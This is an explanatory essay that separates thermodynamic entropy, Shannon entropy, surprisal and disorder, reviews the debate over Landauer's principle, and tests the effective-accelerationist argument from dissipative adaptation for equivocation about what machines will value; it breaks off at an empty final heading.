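# Entropy and information in arguments about what machines will value

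## What entropy, information, surprise and disorder mean

Entropy is a quantity that physicists introduced in the nineteenth century to work out how much of a system's heat an engine can turn into useful work. In the 1940s engineers gave the same name to a measure of uncertainty in messages, and in everyday speech the word now means mess, decay and breakdown. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) use all of these senses, and some draw conclusions about what advanced AI systems will want or value. For example, some argue that the physics of heat favours ever more intelligent machines, others that a machine's goals must decay over time, and others that every mind is fundamentally trying to avoid surprise.

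Arguments of this kind can involve equivocation, which means using a word in two senses when the argument works only if the sense stays the same. The mistake is easy to spot in the textbook example "feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so feathers are never dark". It is harder to notice with "entropy", because two of the word's senses have nearly identical formulas and because the two quantities do coincide in a few special cases. To identify those cases, a reader needs to know the formula and unit for each sense, and what the quantity is a property of.

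### Thermodynamic entropy

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius coined the word in 1865 from the Greek for transformation, as Bawden and Robinson (2014), in *A few exciting words*, recount in their history of the concept. He was building on Sadi Carnot's analysis of steam engines. Take a body at absolute temperature T and let a small amount of heat δQ flow into it reversibly, that is, so gently that a slight change of conditions would send the heat back. The body's entropy S then changes by

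dS = δQ / T.

Thermodynamic entropy is measured in joules per kelvin. A gram of ice absorbs about 334 joules as it melts at a steady 273 kelvin (0 °C), so its entropy rises by 334/273, or about 1.2 joules per kelvin. Someone with a thermometer and a calorimeter can get this number without knowing anything about molecules, messages or minds.

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, does not fall. The entropy of a system that isn't isolated can fall. For example, a refrigerator lowers the entropy of the food inside it but raises the entropy of the kitchen by more. Entropy also limits how much work a system can do. At a fixed temperature, the maximum equals the drop in the system's thermodynamic free energy, F = U − TS, where U is its energy, T its temperature and S its entropy.

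Clausius could measure entropy without knowing what it was. Ludwig Boltzmann, an Austrian physicist, explained it in terms of molecules. He distinguished the macrostate of a system (its temperature, pressure, volume and whatever else shows up in bulk) from its microstate, the exact position and velocity of every molecule. The entropy of a macrostate is

S = k ln W,

where W is the number of microstates that fit the macrostate and k, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. When two systems stand side by side their numbers of arrangements multiply, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so that entropies add. Bawden and Robinson illustrate the idea with a bottle of ink in a large tank of water. The ink spreads because vastly more arrangements of molecules look like pale blue water than look like a dark blob in a corner. It could in principle gather itself into a blob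 again, but the wait would be many times the age of the universe. So the second law, on Boltzmann's account, is a statement about overwhelming odds.

Josiah Willard Gibbs, in the United States, dealt with the case in which some microstates are more probable than others. If microstate i has probability pᵢ, then

S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

With W equally likely microstates, every pᵢ is 1/W and Gibbs's formula reduces to Boltzmann's. For ordinary matter in equilibrium, all these definitions agree and give entropy in joules per kelvin. But Clausius's definition applies to a body in equilibrium, while Gibbs's applies to a probability distribution over that body's microstates, and a message can have a probability distribution too.

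### Shannon entropy, surprisal and information

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, arrived at nearly the same expression while studying communication rather than heat. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* describes the engineer's problem as reproducing at one place a message sent from another. The difficulty depends on how many other messages could have been sent and how likely each one was, not on what the message means.

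It helps to begin with a single outcome. The surprisal of an outcome x is

−log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that some stated model gives to x. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, an outcome with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certainty has none. The same event can have a high surprisal under one model and a low one under another, so a surprisal without a model is not a number at all.

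Surprisal also differs from the feeling of surprise, though the two often go together. If every pattern of dots on an untuned television is equally likely, each screenful of static has a very low probability, and its surprisal is hundreds of thousands of bits. But static bores viewers, because each screenful is the kind of meaningless pattern they expected.

Shannon entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution:

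H = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since most tosses come out as expected. Savitsky (2024) explains in *What Is Entropy?* that entropy corresponds to the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out what a message contains. The variable x can be anything with a probability distribution, from letters to card hands to next week's weather, and one object can have as many Shannon entropies as there are ways of describing it. A claim about "the entropy of a mind" or "the entropy of society" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the variable and the distribution.

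In Shannon's theory, "information" is the difference between two average surprisals. If learning Y lowers the average surprisal of X from 5 bits to 2, then Y carries 3 bits of information about X. The most information a noisy line can carry per use is its channel capacity. Shannon's use of the word differs confusingly from the ordinary one. A page of random letters carries more Shannon information than a page of a physics textbook, because each letter of the textbook is easier to guess from the ones before. Savitsky quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who distinguishes the two terms by calling entropy the information one lacks and information what one has.

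### The cost of a wrong model

So far the distribution has been the true one. Often there are two distributions in play, the one that the world follows and the one that somebody believes. Write p for the source and q for the model. The average surprisal that the modeller meets is the cross-entropy,

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

and the part of it that a better model would have saved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

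D(p, q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p, q) − H(p).

Suppose that a coin is fair but someone models it as landing heads 90 per cent of the time. Under that model, heads has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits. Since each comes up half the time, the average is (0.15 + 3.32)/2, or 1.74 bits a toss. The right model would have given an average of 1 bit, and the divergence is the difference, 0.74 bits. Over a long run, a code designed for the 90/10 model will use 0.74 more binary digits per toss than necessary to record the results. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model and source agree. Swapping the model and source can change it. If someone models a 90/10 coin as fair, the average is 1 bit a toss when 0.47 would be enough, so the divergence is 0.53 bits.

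These two quantities turn up constantly in AI, because developers train language models by lowering the cross-entropy between actual text and the model's predictions. A fall in cross-entropy means that the model predicts better. It does not mean that the text has become more orderly, or that the computer has lost any thermodynamic entropy. (Related measures, such as description length and the variational free energy of statistics, also take their values from a distribution and a model, and need the same care.)

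| Quantity | Formula | Unit | What it is a property of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic entropy | dS = δQ/T; S = k ln W; S = −k Σ p ln p | joules per kelvin | a physical system in a given macrostate, or a distribution over its microstates |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ p log p | bits or nats | a distribution over any variable |
| Surprisal | −log p(x) | bits or nats | one outcome under a stated model |
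| Cross-entropy | −Σ p log q | bits or nats | a source together with a model |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Σ p log (p/q) | bits or nats | a source together with a model |
| Disorder | none | none | whatever an onlooker finds untidy |

For a continuous variable, such as position, the sum that defines entropy becomes an integral over a probability density. The resulting "entropy" depends on the units of measurement (metres or millimetres) and can be negative. Divergence does not depend on the units, because they cancel.

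### Bits against joules per kelvin

The Gibbs and Shannon formulas differ only by a constant and the base of the logarithm, so bits can be converted to joules per kelvin. One bit equals k ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. The gram of ice therefore gains roughly 1.3 × 10²³ bits as it melts. A terabyte of random data, which is 8 × 10¹² bits, has an entropy of less than 10⁻¹⁰ joules per kelvin, so it would take about 16 billion terabytes to match the ice's gain.

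Warming a gram of water by about five billionths of a degree changes its thermodynamic entropy by as much as a terabyte of data represents. So an argument that moves from the entropy of a machine's data to the entropy of the machine itself will probably arrive at a physical effect too small to support its conclusion, even if the conversion is legitimate.

### Why disorder is neither

Bawden and Robinson trace the idea that entropy is disorder to Boltzmann, and add that it is not an entirely accurate reading of the statistics. People still use it because it often gives the right answer. Broken eggs and spilled ink, for example, are both messier and higher in entropy than they were before. But disorder and entropy don't always increase together, and hard spheres are the clearest example.

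Hard spheres are idealised billiard balls that cannot overlap and otherwise exert no force on one another. All permitted arrangements of them have the same potential energy, so at a given temperature and volume the U in F = U − TS is the same for every arrangement, and the state with the lowest free energy is the one with the highest entropy. Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright simulated hard spheres on a computer in 1957 and found that at high enough density the balls form a crystal rather than a jumble. Freezing begins when the balls fill about 49 per cent of the space, and above about 55 per cent the whole system is crystalline. Peter Pusey and William van Megen saw the same thing in 1986 with tiny plastic spheres in a liquid.

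The balls form a crystal without any force pulling them into rows. In a dense jumble they press against their neighbours, and a random packing jams when the balls fill around 64 per cent of the space. Regular stacking can fill up to 74 per cent, so at any density below that it leaves each ball some room to move. That extra room adds more microstates than the regular arrangement removes. Although anyone looking at the crystal would call it more orderly than the jumble, it forms because it has the higher entropy.

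Savitsky gives an everyday example from the physicist Carlo Rovelli. As a student, Rovelli had just learned that disorder always grows when he shook a jar of oil and water at home and watched the liquids separate. The separation transfers energy to the motion of the molecules, which we can't see, so the total entropy rises even though the jar looks tidier.

A pack of cards shows how the everyday idea of entropy as disorder misdescribes Shannon entropy. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways to order 52 cards. After a thorough shuffle all of them are equally likely, and the entropy of that distribution is about 226 bits. A single ordering, whether jumbled or sorted, has a surprisal but no Shannon entropy. Under the shuffling model that surprisal is 226 bits for every ordering, including the factory order. For someone who has secretly noted every card, one ordering has probability 1 and the entropy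 is zero, however messy the cards look. The pack's thermodynamic entropy is also practically the same in any order. By the conversion above, 226 bits correspond to 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per kelvin, far less than the entropy the pack gains from the warmth of the dealer's hands.

### Where the physical and informational quantities meet

None of this rules out real connections between these quantities. A bridge principle is a stated, testable claim that connects two of them, and physics has some good candidates.

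The most general link between Shannon entropy and thermodynamic entropy comes from the American physicist E. T. Jaynes. According to Savitsky, Jaynes recast statistical mechanics in two 1957 papers as a method of inference from incomplete measurements. He argued for choosing the distribution over microstates that has the greatest Shannon entropy among those that fit the measurements, because any other would build in an assumption without evidence. If the experimenter knows only the average energy, this method gives each microstate a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), the distribution physicists were already using for a system in equilibrium. Multiplying its Shannon entropy in nats by k gives the thermodynamic entropy. So S = kH holds for one variable, the microstate, and for one distribution over it.

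Jaynes's reading raises the question of whose measurements count. He answered with an invented example in which two kinds of argon differ only in whether they dissolve in whifnium, an undiscovered element. Before whifnium is discovered, no instrument registers a change in entropy when the two gases mix. Afterward, a chemist can tell the gases apart, calculate an increase in entropy when they mix, and even build a piston that draws work from the mixing. Savitsky concludes that entropy is relative to an observer, and calls it a measure of ignorance. That seems right in a limited sense, because what an experimenter can distinguish and manipulate determines which macrostates there are. But once the macrostates are settled, entropy is a matter of measurement, and forgetting a few facts about an ice cube does not change the heat it takes to melt it.

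Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had found a more mechanical link three decades before. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell had imagined a tiny being, later called "Maxwell's demon", that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so violates the second law. Szilard (1929), in *On the Decrease of Entropy in a Thermodynamic System*, reduced the demon's task to a single molecule in a cylinder. Someone slides a partition into the middle, notes which side the molecule is on, and lets the molecule push the partition towards the empty side. The gas expands to its old volume, drawing kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings and turning all of it into work, which lowers the entropy of the surroundings by k ln 2. The cycle can then be repeated. Szilard argued that the second law holds only if measurement itself produces at least k ln 2 of entropy on average. He first derived this by assuming the second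 law, then found the same amount by analysing an inanimate measuring device. If the partition goes in off-centre, so that the molecule is on one side with probability w₁ and on the other with w₂, the entropy of the surroundings falls on average by −k(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂). Shannon published the same formula nineteen years later.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, traced the unavoidable heat to a different source. His 1961 paper *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* considers a particle that can rest in either of two wells, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, and an operation that leaves the particle in the 1 well wherever it started. An operator who knows that the particle is in the 0 well can push it over the hump and slow it down on the far side, recovering all the energy. An operator who knows that it is already in the 1 well can leave it alone. But a computer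 applies the same push in both cases, and without friction no single push can leave the particle in the 1 well from either start. If such a process were run backwards, one starting condition would have to lead to two different outcomes, which the deterministic laws of mechanics exclude. The device therefore has to release heat. Landauer called an operation logically irreversible when its output does not determine its input, and held that every such operation releases heat of the order of kT.

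The usual, more precise statement of Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Erasing a terabyte therefore releases at least 23 billionths of a joule, roughly the energy needed to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by two millimetres. Landauer acknowledged that practical machines give off many orders of magnitude more. The minimum is the same whether the bit is part of a moral rule or of gibberish.

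### Norton's doubts and the replies

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has long held that most of this is a mistake. Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, objects first to the shared word, citing the physicist Dirk ter Haar, who warned in 1966 that the entropy of information theory is not a thermodynamic quantity and that using the same term for both is misleading. Sharing a formula is also little evidence of a connection by itself. Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, compares p log p to the mean or variance of a distribution, which statisticians calculate for both rainfall and exam marks without assuming that the two are connected.

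In 1998 John Earman and John Norton posed a dilemma for anyone who uses information to explain why Maxwell's demon fails. Either the explanation assumes the second law, in which case information adds nothing, or it needs a new principle about information, for which nobody has given independent grounds. Charles Bennett, who had done most to develop Landauer's idea, had argued that the demon fails because it must erase its memory. By Norton's account, Bennett accepted the first option and defended Landauer's principle as a teaching aid, useful for showing that not every act of information processing has to dissipate energy.

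Norton raises a subtler objection, based on a distinction between two kinds of probability. A gas molecule in an open box moves throughout it, and the probability of finding it on the left reflects how much time it spends there. Norton calls such probabilities dynamic. When a partition traps the molecule so that it can store a 0 or a 1, the molecule must stay on one side for the memory to work. The probability that it is on the left then reflects only someone's uncertainty, and is static. Norton says that Landauer and his successors put static probabilities into a formula that yields a thermodynamic entropy only for dynamic ones.

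He backs this with a calculation. Let V₀ and V₁ be the volumes of microstates that go with the two memory states, and p₀ and p₁ the static probabilities of finding a 0 or a 1. Erasure has to merge the two volumes, and the average increase in entropy is at least

−k [p₀ ln (V₀/(V₀+V₁)) + p₁ ln (V₁/(V₀+V₁))].

This is a cross-entropy. The static probabilities serve as the source distribution and the volume fractions as the model distribution, and the bound equals k times the Shannon entropy only where the two agree. A memory with equal halves that holds a 0 nine times in ten has a Shannon entropy of 0.47 bits, but its bound is a full bit, or k ln 2, whatever the probabilities are. Norton observes that the erasure procedures in the literature all produce k ln 2 of entropy for such a device. He accepts Landauer's figure for the standard symmetrical memory but rejects the claim that information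 explains it.

Norton thinks the most serious objection concerns fluctuations. At the scale of molecules everything jitters, so a process that runs close to equilibrium is nearly as likely to reverse as to finish. To make completion more likely than reversal by a factor of r, some part of the apparatus must produce entropy of at least k ln r. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k, more than four times the k ln 2 at issue, and this minimum applies to every step of a process, whatever its logic. If Norton is right, the entropy Landauer describes is real in the symmetrical case but much smaller than the entropy needed to overcome fluctuations.

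In *Landauer Defended* (2013), James Ladyman and Katie Robertson respond to a different part of Norton's critique. Norton had described a procedure that seems to erase a bit without dissipating heat, by detecting where the molecule is and moving it only if it is on the wrong side. Ladyman and Robertson reply that this uses the same bit as both the control, which determines the operation, and the target, which the operation changes. They allow only operations in which control and target are physically separate. The control then keeps a record of the old value, so no information has been erased. Their point is close to Landauer's own remark about the operator who already knows where the particle is.

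Wayne Myrvold met the worry about fluctuations by deriving the principle afresh from statistical mechanics. Earlier proofs had assumed that some molecular processes are perfectly reversible. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, makes no such assumption and works with expected values of heat, so that fluctuations are in the calculation from the start. If one operation takes two distinguishable states to the same final state, with dissipations δ₁ and δ₂, then

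exp(−δ₁/k) + exp(−δ₂/k) ≤ 1.

The average dissipation is therefore at least k ln 2. A design that dissipates little in one of the two cases must dissipate much more in the other. If δ₁ is 0.1k, for example, δ₂ is at least 2.35k. Szilard's condition on the entropy produced by measurement has the same form.

Myrvold and Norton (2023) explain in a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, that this does not refute Norton. Myrvold counts the dissipation inside the system and its heat bath and leaves out whatever drives the change, whereas Norton insists on counting the driving machinery as well, so both results can hold. Jordan and Manikandan (2019) answer Norton by pointing to laboratory tests that agree with the principle. Those tests are good evidence for the dissipation inside a small system, but they do less to settle Norton's complaint about the total unless the experimenters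 also count the entropy that their lasers and electronics produce.

The dispute over Landauer's principle matters little to arguments about what machines will value. If the principle is sound, erasing information from memory must release at least a minimum amount of heat. That would not make "information" and "heat" interchangeable in general, and nobody in the dispute claims that it would.

### How the name came to be shared

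In a well-known story, John von Neumann told Shannon to call his measure entropy because nobody knows what entropy really is, which would give him the advantage in any debate. Savitsky repeats the story with a "supposedly". When Price (1984) asked Shannon about it in an interview, Shannon was "quite sure" it had not happened. Price pointed out that Shannon had already used the word in a 1945 cryptography report, with a comparison to statistical mechanics. The resemblance was openly acknowledged at the time. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credits von Neumann with tracing Shannon's work back to Boltzmann's 1894 remark that entropy is related to "missing information".

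The name spread quickly. *TMI*, a chapter on Shannon's fame, describes how *Fortune* introduced his theory to the public in 1953 with comparisons to relativity and quantum theory that Shannon had asked the writer to tone down. Someone proposed using the theory to study birdsong. In 1955 the chairman of the engineers' professional group on information theory asked in print whether the group should branch out into management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

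Shannon answered in 1956 with a piece of under 600 words called "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had become a fashion, and that its success could collapse overnight once people noticed that "a few exciting words like information, entropy, redundancy" did not solve all their problems. He did not object to other fields using the theory, and he thought some early results were promising. But the core of the subject was a branch of mathematics, and applying it elsewhere required "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification", not just borrowing its words. The economist Paul Samuelson was ruder in 1965, when, according to Bawden and Robinson, he said that searching for a social counterpart of the physicist's entropy was the mark of a crank.

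### How to test an argument for equivocation

Shannon's advice can be turned into a procedure. Here is a toy argument to try it on:

- A disc full of random data has maximum entropy.
- A system at maximum entropy can do no work.
- So a disc full of random data can do no work.

The first step in comparing uses of the word "entropy" is to name the variable, the distribution and the observer in each. In the opening premise, the variable is the string of bits on the disc, the distribution makes all strings equally likely, and the observer is someone who has not read the disc. In the next premise, the variable is the microstate of an isolated body, the distribution is that of thermal equilibrium, and the observer is an engineer with a thermometer and a pressure gauge. The two premises therefore seem to be about different subjects.

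The next step is to replace the word "entropy" with its definition in each premise. The premises become "the distribution over the disc's contents has the largest possible value of −Σ p log p" and "a body in complete thermal equilibrium can do no work", and nothing about the disc follows from them. The substitution is tedious, but this step does the most to expose a bad argument, because a definition can't change its meaning partway through as easily as a familiar word can.

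An argument that changes the sense of a term needs a bridge principle to connect the two senses. Landauer's principle can connect information to thermodynamics. If it holds, an engineer could in theory draw up to 23 billionths of a joule from a blank terabyte at room temperature, but not from a random one. That is a very small effect, and it isn't the conclusion the argument claims to reach. The physicist Ingo Müller, whom Bawden and Robinson also quote, says that anyone who takes entropy into another field should take temperature, heat and work along with it. If someone argues from the entropy of a set of goals and can't say what corresponds to temperature, the second law doesn't support the argument.

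The last step is to find the value premise, the claim that something is wanted or good, as opposed to likely or possible. If the toy argument went on to say "so an intelligent machine will try to keep its discs in order", facts about discs would not be enough to support that conclusion. The machine might want blank discs for their own sake, as a final goal, or because free space helps with something else, as an instrumental goal. Either way, the argument needs a premise about what this machine wants, and that premise can't come from thermodynamics.

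A loose use of "entropy" is not always an equivocation, and the charge is too easy to make. A writer who says that an old institution runs down like an unwound clock is drawing an open analogy, and the right response is to ask how far the likeness goes. Jaynes says that thermodynamic entropy is k times the Shannon entropy of a particular distribution. He may be wrong, but he is not switching senses, because he asserts the identity openly and gives reasons for it. The same goes for Landauer's defenders when they use a model of a memory device to derive how much heat erasure must release. Norton's charge of equivocation fits them less well than it fits people who carry the formula from one field to another because both fields call it entropy.

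Some arguments just have a false premise. "The entropy of every system increases" uses "entropy" in its thermodynamic sense throughout, but it is false because a refrigerator lowers the entropy of its contents. A bridge principle would not fix the argument, because the premise needs to be limited to isolated systems.

A critic who accuses an argument of equivocation therefore has to show that it fails under each sense of the ambiguous word, with that sense held fixed throughout, either because a premise is false or because the conclusion doesn't follow. Showing that the word has two senses is not enough. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows under even one consistent reading, the argument is sound, and the ambiguity is only a flaw in the writing.

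## The argument that thermodynamics favours ever more intelligence

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that people should develop AI and other technology as fast as they can. Its founders defend it partly on grounds of physics. One of them is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, later founded the chip company Extropic, and writes online as Beff Jezos. With an anonymous collaborator who goes by Bayeslord, he set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a manifesto in short points. In order, the argument runs:

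- When an outside source of energy drives a collection of matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of that energy and dissipate it as heat. Life began in this way.
- Intelligence lets living things, and the companies and states they make up, find and capture more free energy.
- So the universe favours futures with more intelligence in them.
- So people should help to bring those futures about, with no special loyalty to biological intelligence over any other kind.

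The e/acc argument draws on a real trend. *Beyond fatalism* (Merlo and Barandiaran, 2024) describes how life has moved on to ever more powerful sources of energy, from chemicals in rock to sunlight, oxygen, flesh and finally fire, and has grown more complex as it did so. Human societies went from foraging to farming to fossil fuels. Anyone who rejects the e/acc argument still has to explain that history. Verdon and Bayeslord explain it with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which gives their argument most of its scientific authority.

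### England's result, term by term

England started from a relation that Gavin Crooks, another physicist, derived in 1999. Picture some particles in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature T, while an outside force, such as flickering light, does work on them. Film what the particles do, and then ask how likely they would be to do the same thing in reverse, with the outside force also running backwards. If they gave off heat Q in the original film, then

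P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(Q/kT).

A process that gives off 10kT of heat is therefore about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. When Verdon and Bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures more free energy, this is presumably the exponential they have in mind. But Crooks compared each process with its own reverse, not with a rival process. Taking logarithms gives

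ln P(forward) = ln P(backward) + Q/kT.

If Q is larger, the forward process may be more likely, or the backward process may be less likely and the forward one as likely as before. The relation alone doesn't determine which.

To compare rivals, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, applied the relation to two outcomes, A and B, that a system might reach from the same start in the same time. With some simplifying assumptions they obtained

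ln [P(A)/P(B)] = ln (Ω_A/Ω_B) + ln (R_A/R_B) + (Ψ_A − Ψ_B) − (Φ_A − Φ_B).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Ω measures how many microstates count as the outcome. The more there are, the likelier the outcome. In the later journal version, Perunov and colleagues use closeness to equilibrium here instead, meaning how probable the outcome would be if the driving stopped and the system settled down.
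- R is the chance of returning from the outcome to the start in the same time, with the driving force reversed. Oddly, an easy return makes an outcome more likely, because a low barrier speeds up traffic in both directions.
- Ψ is the average heat that the system gives off on the way to the outcome, divided by kT. More heat makes the outcome likelier.
- Φ reflects how much that heat varies from one run to the next, and it counts against the outcome. If the heat follows a normal distribution, Φ is half its variance in units of kT.

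Dissipative adaptation is the claim that, among outcomes that have equally many microstates and are equally easy to return from, the likeliest are those the system reaches by reliably giving off a lot of heat. Energy from outside lifts the system over a barrier that it would rarely cross by chance. If the system then loses that energy as heat, it lacks the energy to cross back. As these changes accumulate, the system's shape comes to reflect the force that drove it.

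The condition "all else equal" matters a great deal, because an outcome that dissipates less can still be more likely. To take invented numbers, suppose that A gives off 10kT on average with a standard deviation of 4kT, and B gives off 6kT with a standard deviation of 1kT. Then Ψ − Φ is 10 − 8 = 2 for A and 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 for B. If nothing else differs, B is about 33 times as likely as A. Or suppose that neither varies, so that A has an advantage of 4kT, but that a return from A is a thousand times less likely than a return from B. That lowers A by 6.9 on the logarithmic scale, which makes B about 18 times as likely.

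The outcomes that interest Verdon are hard to reverse. Cities, for example, do not turn back into ore and limestone in any reasonable time. The R term therefore counts heavily against such outcomes, and nobody knows how to calculate it for anything so complicated.

Perunov and colleagues illustrate their equation with a particle that starts in the middle of three energy wells in a row and hops between them. The driving force makes the left-hand well and the barrier beside it rise and fall together, so a hop back from the left is always as hard as a hop back from the right. If the undriven barriers are 10kT high, a hop to the left is about 150 times as likely as one to the right at the best moment of the cycle. The hop to the left gives off 5kT of heat, while the hop to the right gives off none. This matches the equation, but they had to contrive the driving force to keep the return hops equally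 hard. In their other example, the particle can reach a well over either of two barriers that rise and fall in opposite phase. A single quantity sets both the average height of the barriers and the size of their swings. When it increases, the average heat stays at zero and the spread of the heat grows, but the particle reaches the well less often because the barriers are higher on average.

England was cautious about how far the idea goes. In 2015 he called it a speculative hypothesis that a large system would have a vast and varied set of equally accessible states, and said that experimenters must test this case by case. He acknowledged that rare runs with unusually little heat can dominate exponential averages like the ones in his equations. He also pointed out that something that has absorbed energy in the past may not keep absorbing it. A wine glass that resonates with a singer's note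 takes in energy until it shatters, and the pieces no longer resonate with the note. Close to equilibrium, a system settles into the steady state that produces the least entropy, so dissipation doesn't always rise over time.

There is some evidence for the theory within these limits, all of it about particles. Perunov and colleagues mention a simulated mixture of chemicals whose resonance shifted towards the frequency of the force driving it, and an experiment in which silver particles assembling under laser light did something similar. *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (Quanta Magazine, 2017) covered the first tests of England's hypothesis, which appeared to show order arising in driven chemistry. In a 2016 interview with Nautilus, England avoided the words "information" and "consciousness" as too loaded. Verdon and Bayeslord, by contrast, use the theory to predict that intelligence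 without consciousness will be at a thermodynamic disadvantage, but this prediction does not follow from any of the four terms.

### Soil, trees and the Sun

Verdon put the claim more simply in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, saying that people are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass, and that the universe "wants to produce more entropy". A person at rest gives off about 100 watts, while a dark 70-kilogram boulder in full midday sun absorbs about 85 watts and gives it off again. Adding fuel and electricity brings the human figure to about 2,400 watts a head, so Verdon's comparison is right for industrial societies. But sunlight that no living thing absorbs still turns into heat somewhere, so finding out whether life increases the total requires comparing whole systems with and without it.

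Take a square metre of ground that receives 250 watts of sunlight on average. Dark, damp soil absorbs perhaps 90 per cent of it, or 225 watts. The light comes from a source at about 5,800 kelvin and the soil gives the energy off at about 290 kelvin, so the entropy produced each second is roughly

225 × (1/290 − 1/5800) ≈ 0.74 joules per kelvin.

Leaves reflect a little more light than dark soil does, so a tree on the same ground might absorb 85 per cent. At the same temperature as the soil, it would produce about 0.70 joules per kelvin of entropy each second, less than the bare ground. The tree stores around one per cent of the light in sugar and wood, but that energy is released as heat later, when the wood rots or burns. Evaporation from the leaves keeps a tree cooler than soil, and giving off heat at a lower temperature produces more entropy, but the tree would have to be about 15 degrees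 cooler to produce as much entropy as the soil.

The tree produces more entropy than pale sand that reflects 35 per cent of the light, 0.70 against 0.53. A sheet of metal painted black, absorbing 95 per cent, would produce the most, at 0.78. Whether the tree increases entropy production depends mostly on the colour of the ground. A botanist would explain the tree's presence by seeds, rainfall and the plants that its ancestors outgrew.

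Intelligence has so far made very little difference to how fast Earth dissipates energy. The planet absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, while people use about 20 terawatts from all sources, about one six-thousandth as much. If the share of sunlight that Earth reflects changed by one percentage point, through a little more cloud or a little less ice, the power absorbed would change by about 1,700 terawatts, nearly ninety times human energy use.

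Verdon would reply that it is still early. He measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they use, from that of a planet to that of a galaxy. If human energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would match the sunlight Earth absorbs in roughly 440 years. That could happen, but it is an extrapolation from economic history, and England's equation gives no reason to expect growth of 2 per cent rather than zero.

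The claim about the universe as a whole has a more basic problem, because England's derivation is about a system with surroundings. A heat bath at a fixed temperature absorbs the system's heat, and an outside force does work on it. A dish of chemicals under a lamp fits that description, and a planet near a star fits it roughly. The universe has nothing outside it, so far as anyone knows, so it has no external heat bath or outside force. The ordinary second law is enough to describe how its entropy changes, and that law has no term that favours absorbing work.

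Even if producing entropy were the universe's goal, intelligence would be a poor way to achieve it. The Sun has an entropy of about 10³⁵ joules per kelvin, while a black hole of the same mass would have about 10⁵⁴. A civilisation that captured all the Sun's light for ten billion years and radiated it away at the temperature of deep space would produce about 4 × 10⁴³ joules per kelvin. That is some thirty billion times less than the black hole's entropy, so a civilisation that kept its star out of a black hole would be keeping total entropy lower than it could be.

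### Where the words change sense

The argument also shifts between two meanings of "favours". In England's work, an outcome is favoured over another only in the sense that it is more probable. Verdon and Bayeslord begin with that sense, and add in brackets that they mean probability. Much later in the notes, they describe their aim as following the "will of the universe", and by then "favours" means something like "prefers". Ed Walker makes this objection in Emptywheel's *Techbro Theories Of Everything*, a hostile commentary on the manifesto. He writes that physicists use such words as metaphors for equations, and that nobody can safely reason from a metaphor.

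The shift from what is likely to what is wanted is easy to miss because the two often coincide in human behaviour. If a man usually orders fish, he probably likes fish. But a pair of dice is more likely to total seven than two, even though dice have no preferences.

The notes make a similar shift when discussing free energy. Early on, they describe matter adapting "to capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy". Near the end, they describe civilisations becoming better at extracting free energy and "converting it to utility". But entropy and utility are different, and they don't always rise together. A litre of petrol produces about the same heat and entropy in an ambulance as in a bonfire, but it is more useful in the ambulance. An LED bulb gives as much light as an old filament bulb for about a sixth of the electricity, so someone who wanted to maximise entropy would choose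 the filament bulb. Walker notes that England's theory has nothing to do with utility.

Verdon's own work supports the same conclusion. In a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, he said that his company was trying to get 10,000 times more intelligence out of each watt. Such a machine would produce a ten-thousandth of the entropy while doing the same thinking. He also said that civilisation should raise both the watts it uses and the intelligence it gets from each watt, because their product is its total intelligence, which he considers "the ultimate good". That is a clear value premise, but it is about intelligence rather than entropy. He did not get it from thermodynamics, because nothing in the equations makes energy used for thinking more valuable than energy used for anything else.

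The key words have several other senses in the Manifold interview. Verdon said that people who fear AI want to "reduce entropy about the future", which is Shannon entropy, a measure of their uncertainty. He also connected his views to those of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose "free energy" is the variational kind. In Friston's theory living things keep that quantity low, whereas a Kardashev civilisation gathers as much thermodynamic free energy as it can. The two quantities may be related, and Verdon said he was preparing papers on the relationship with people from Friston's school. Until someone states that relationship as a bridge principle, support for one theory does not count as support for the other.

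A defender could repair most of this argument by giving its terms fixed meanings. "Favours" would mean "makes more probable" throughout, and the quantity that grows would be captured free energy, however people use it. The argument would then have a consistent meaning up to and including its third step, but that step would still need better evidence than England's equation, and the last step, about what people should do, would no longer follow.

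### From what is likely to what is good

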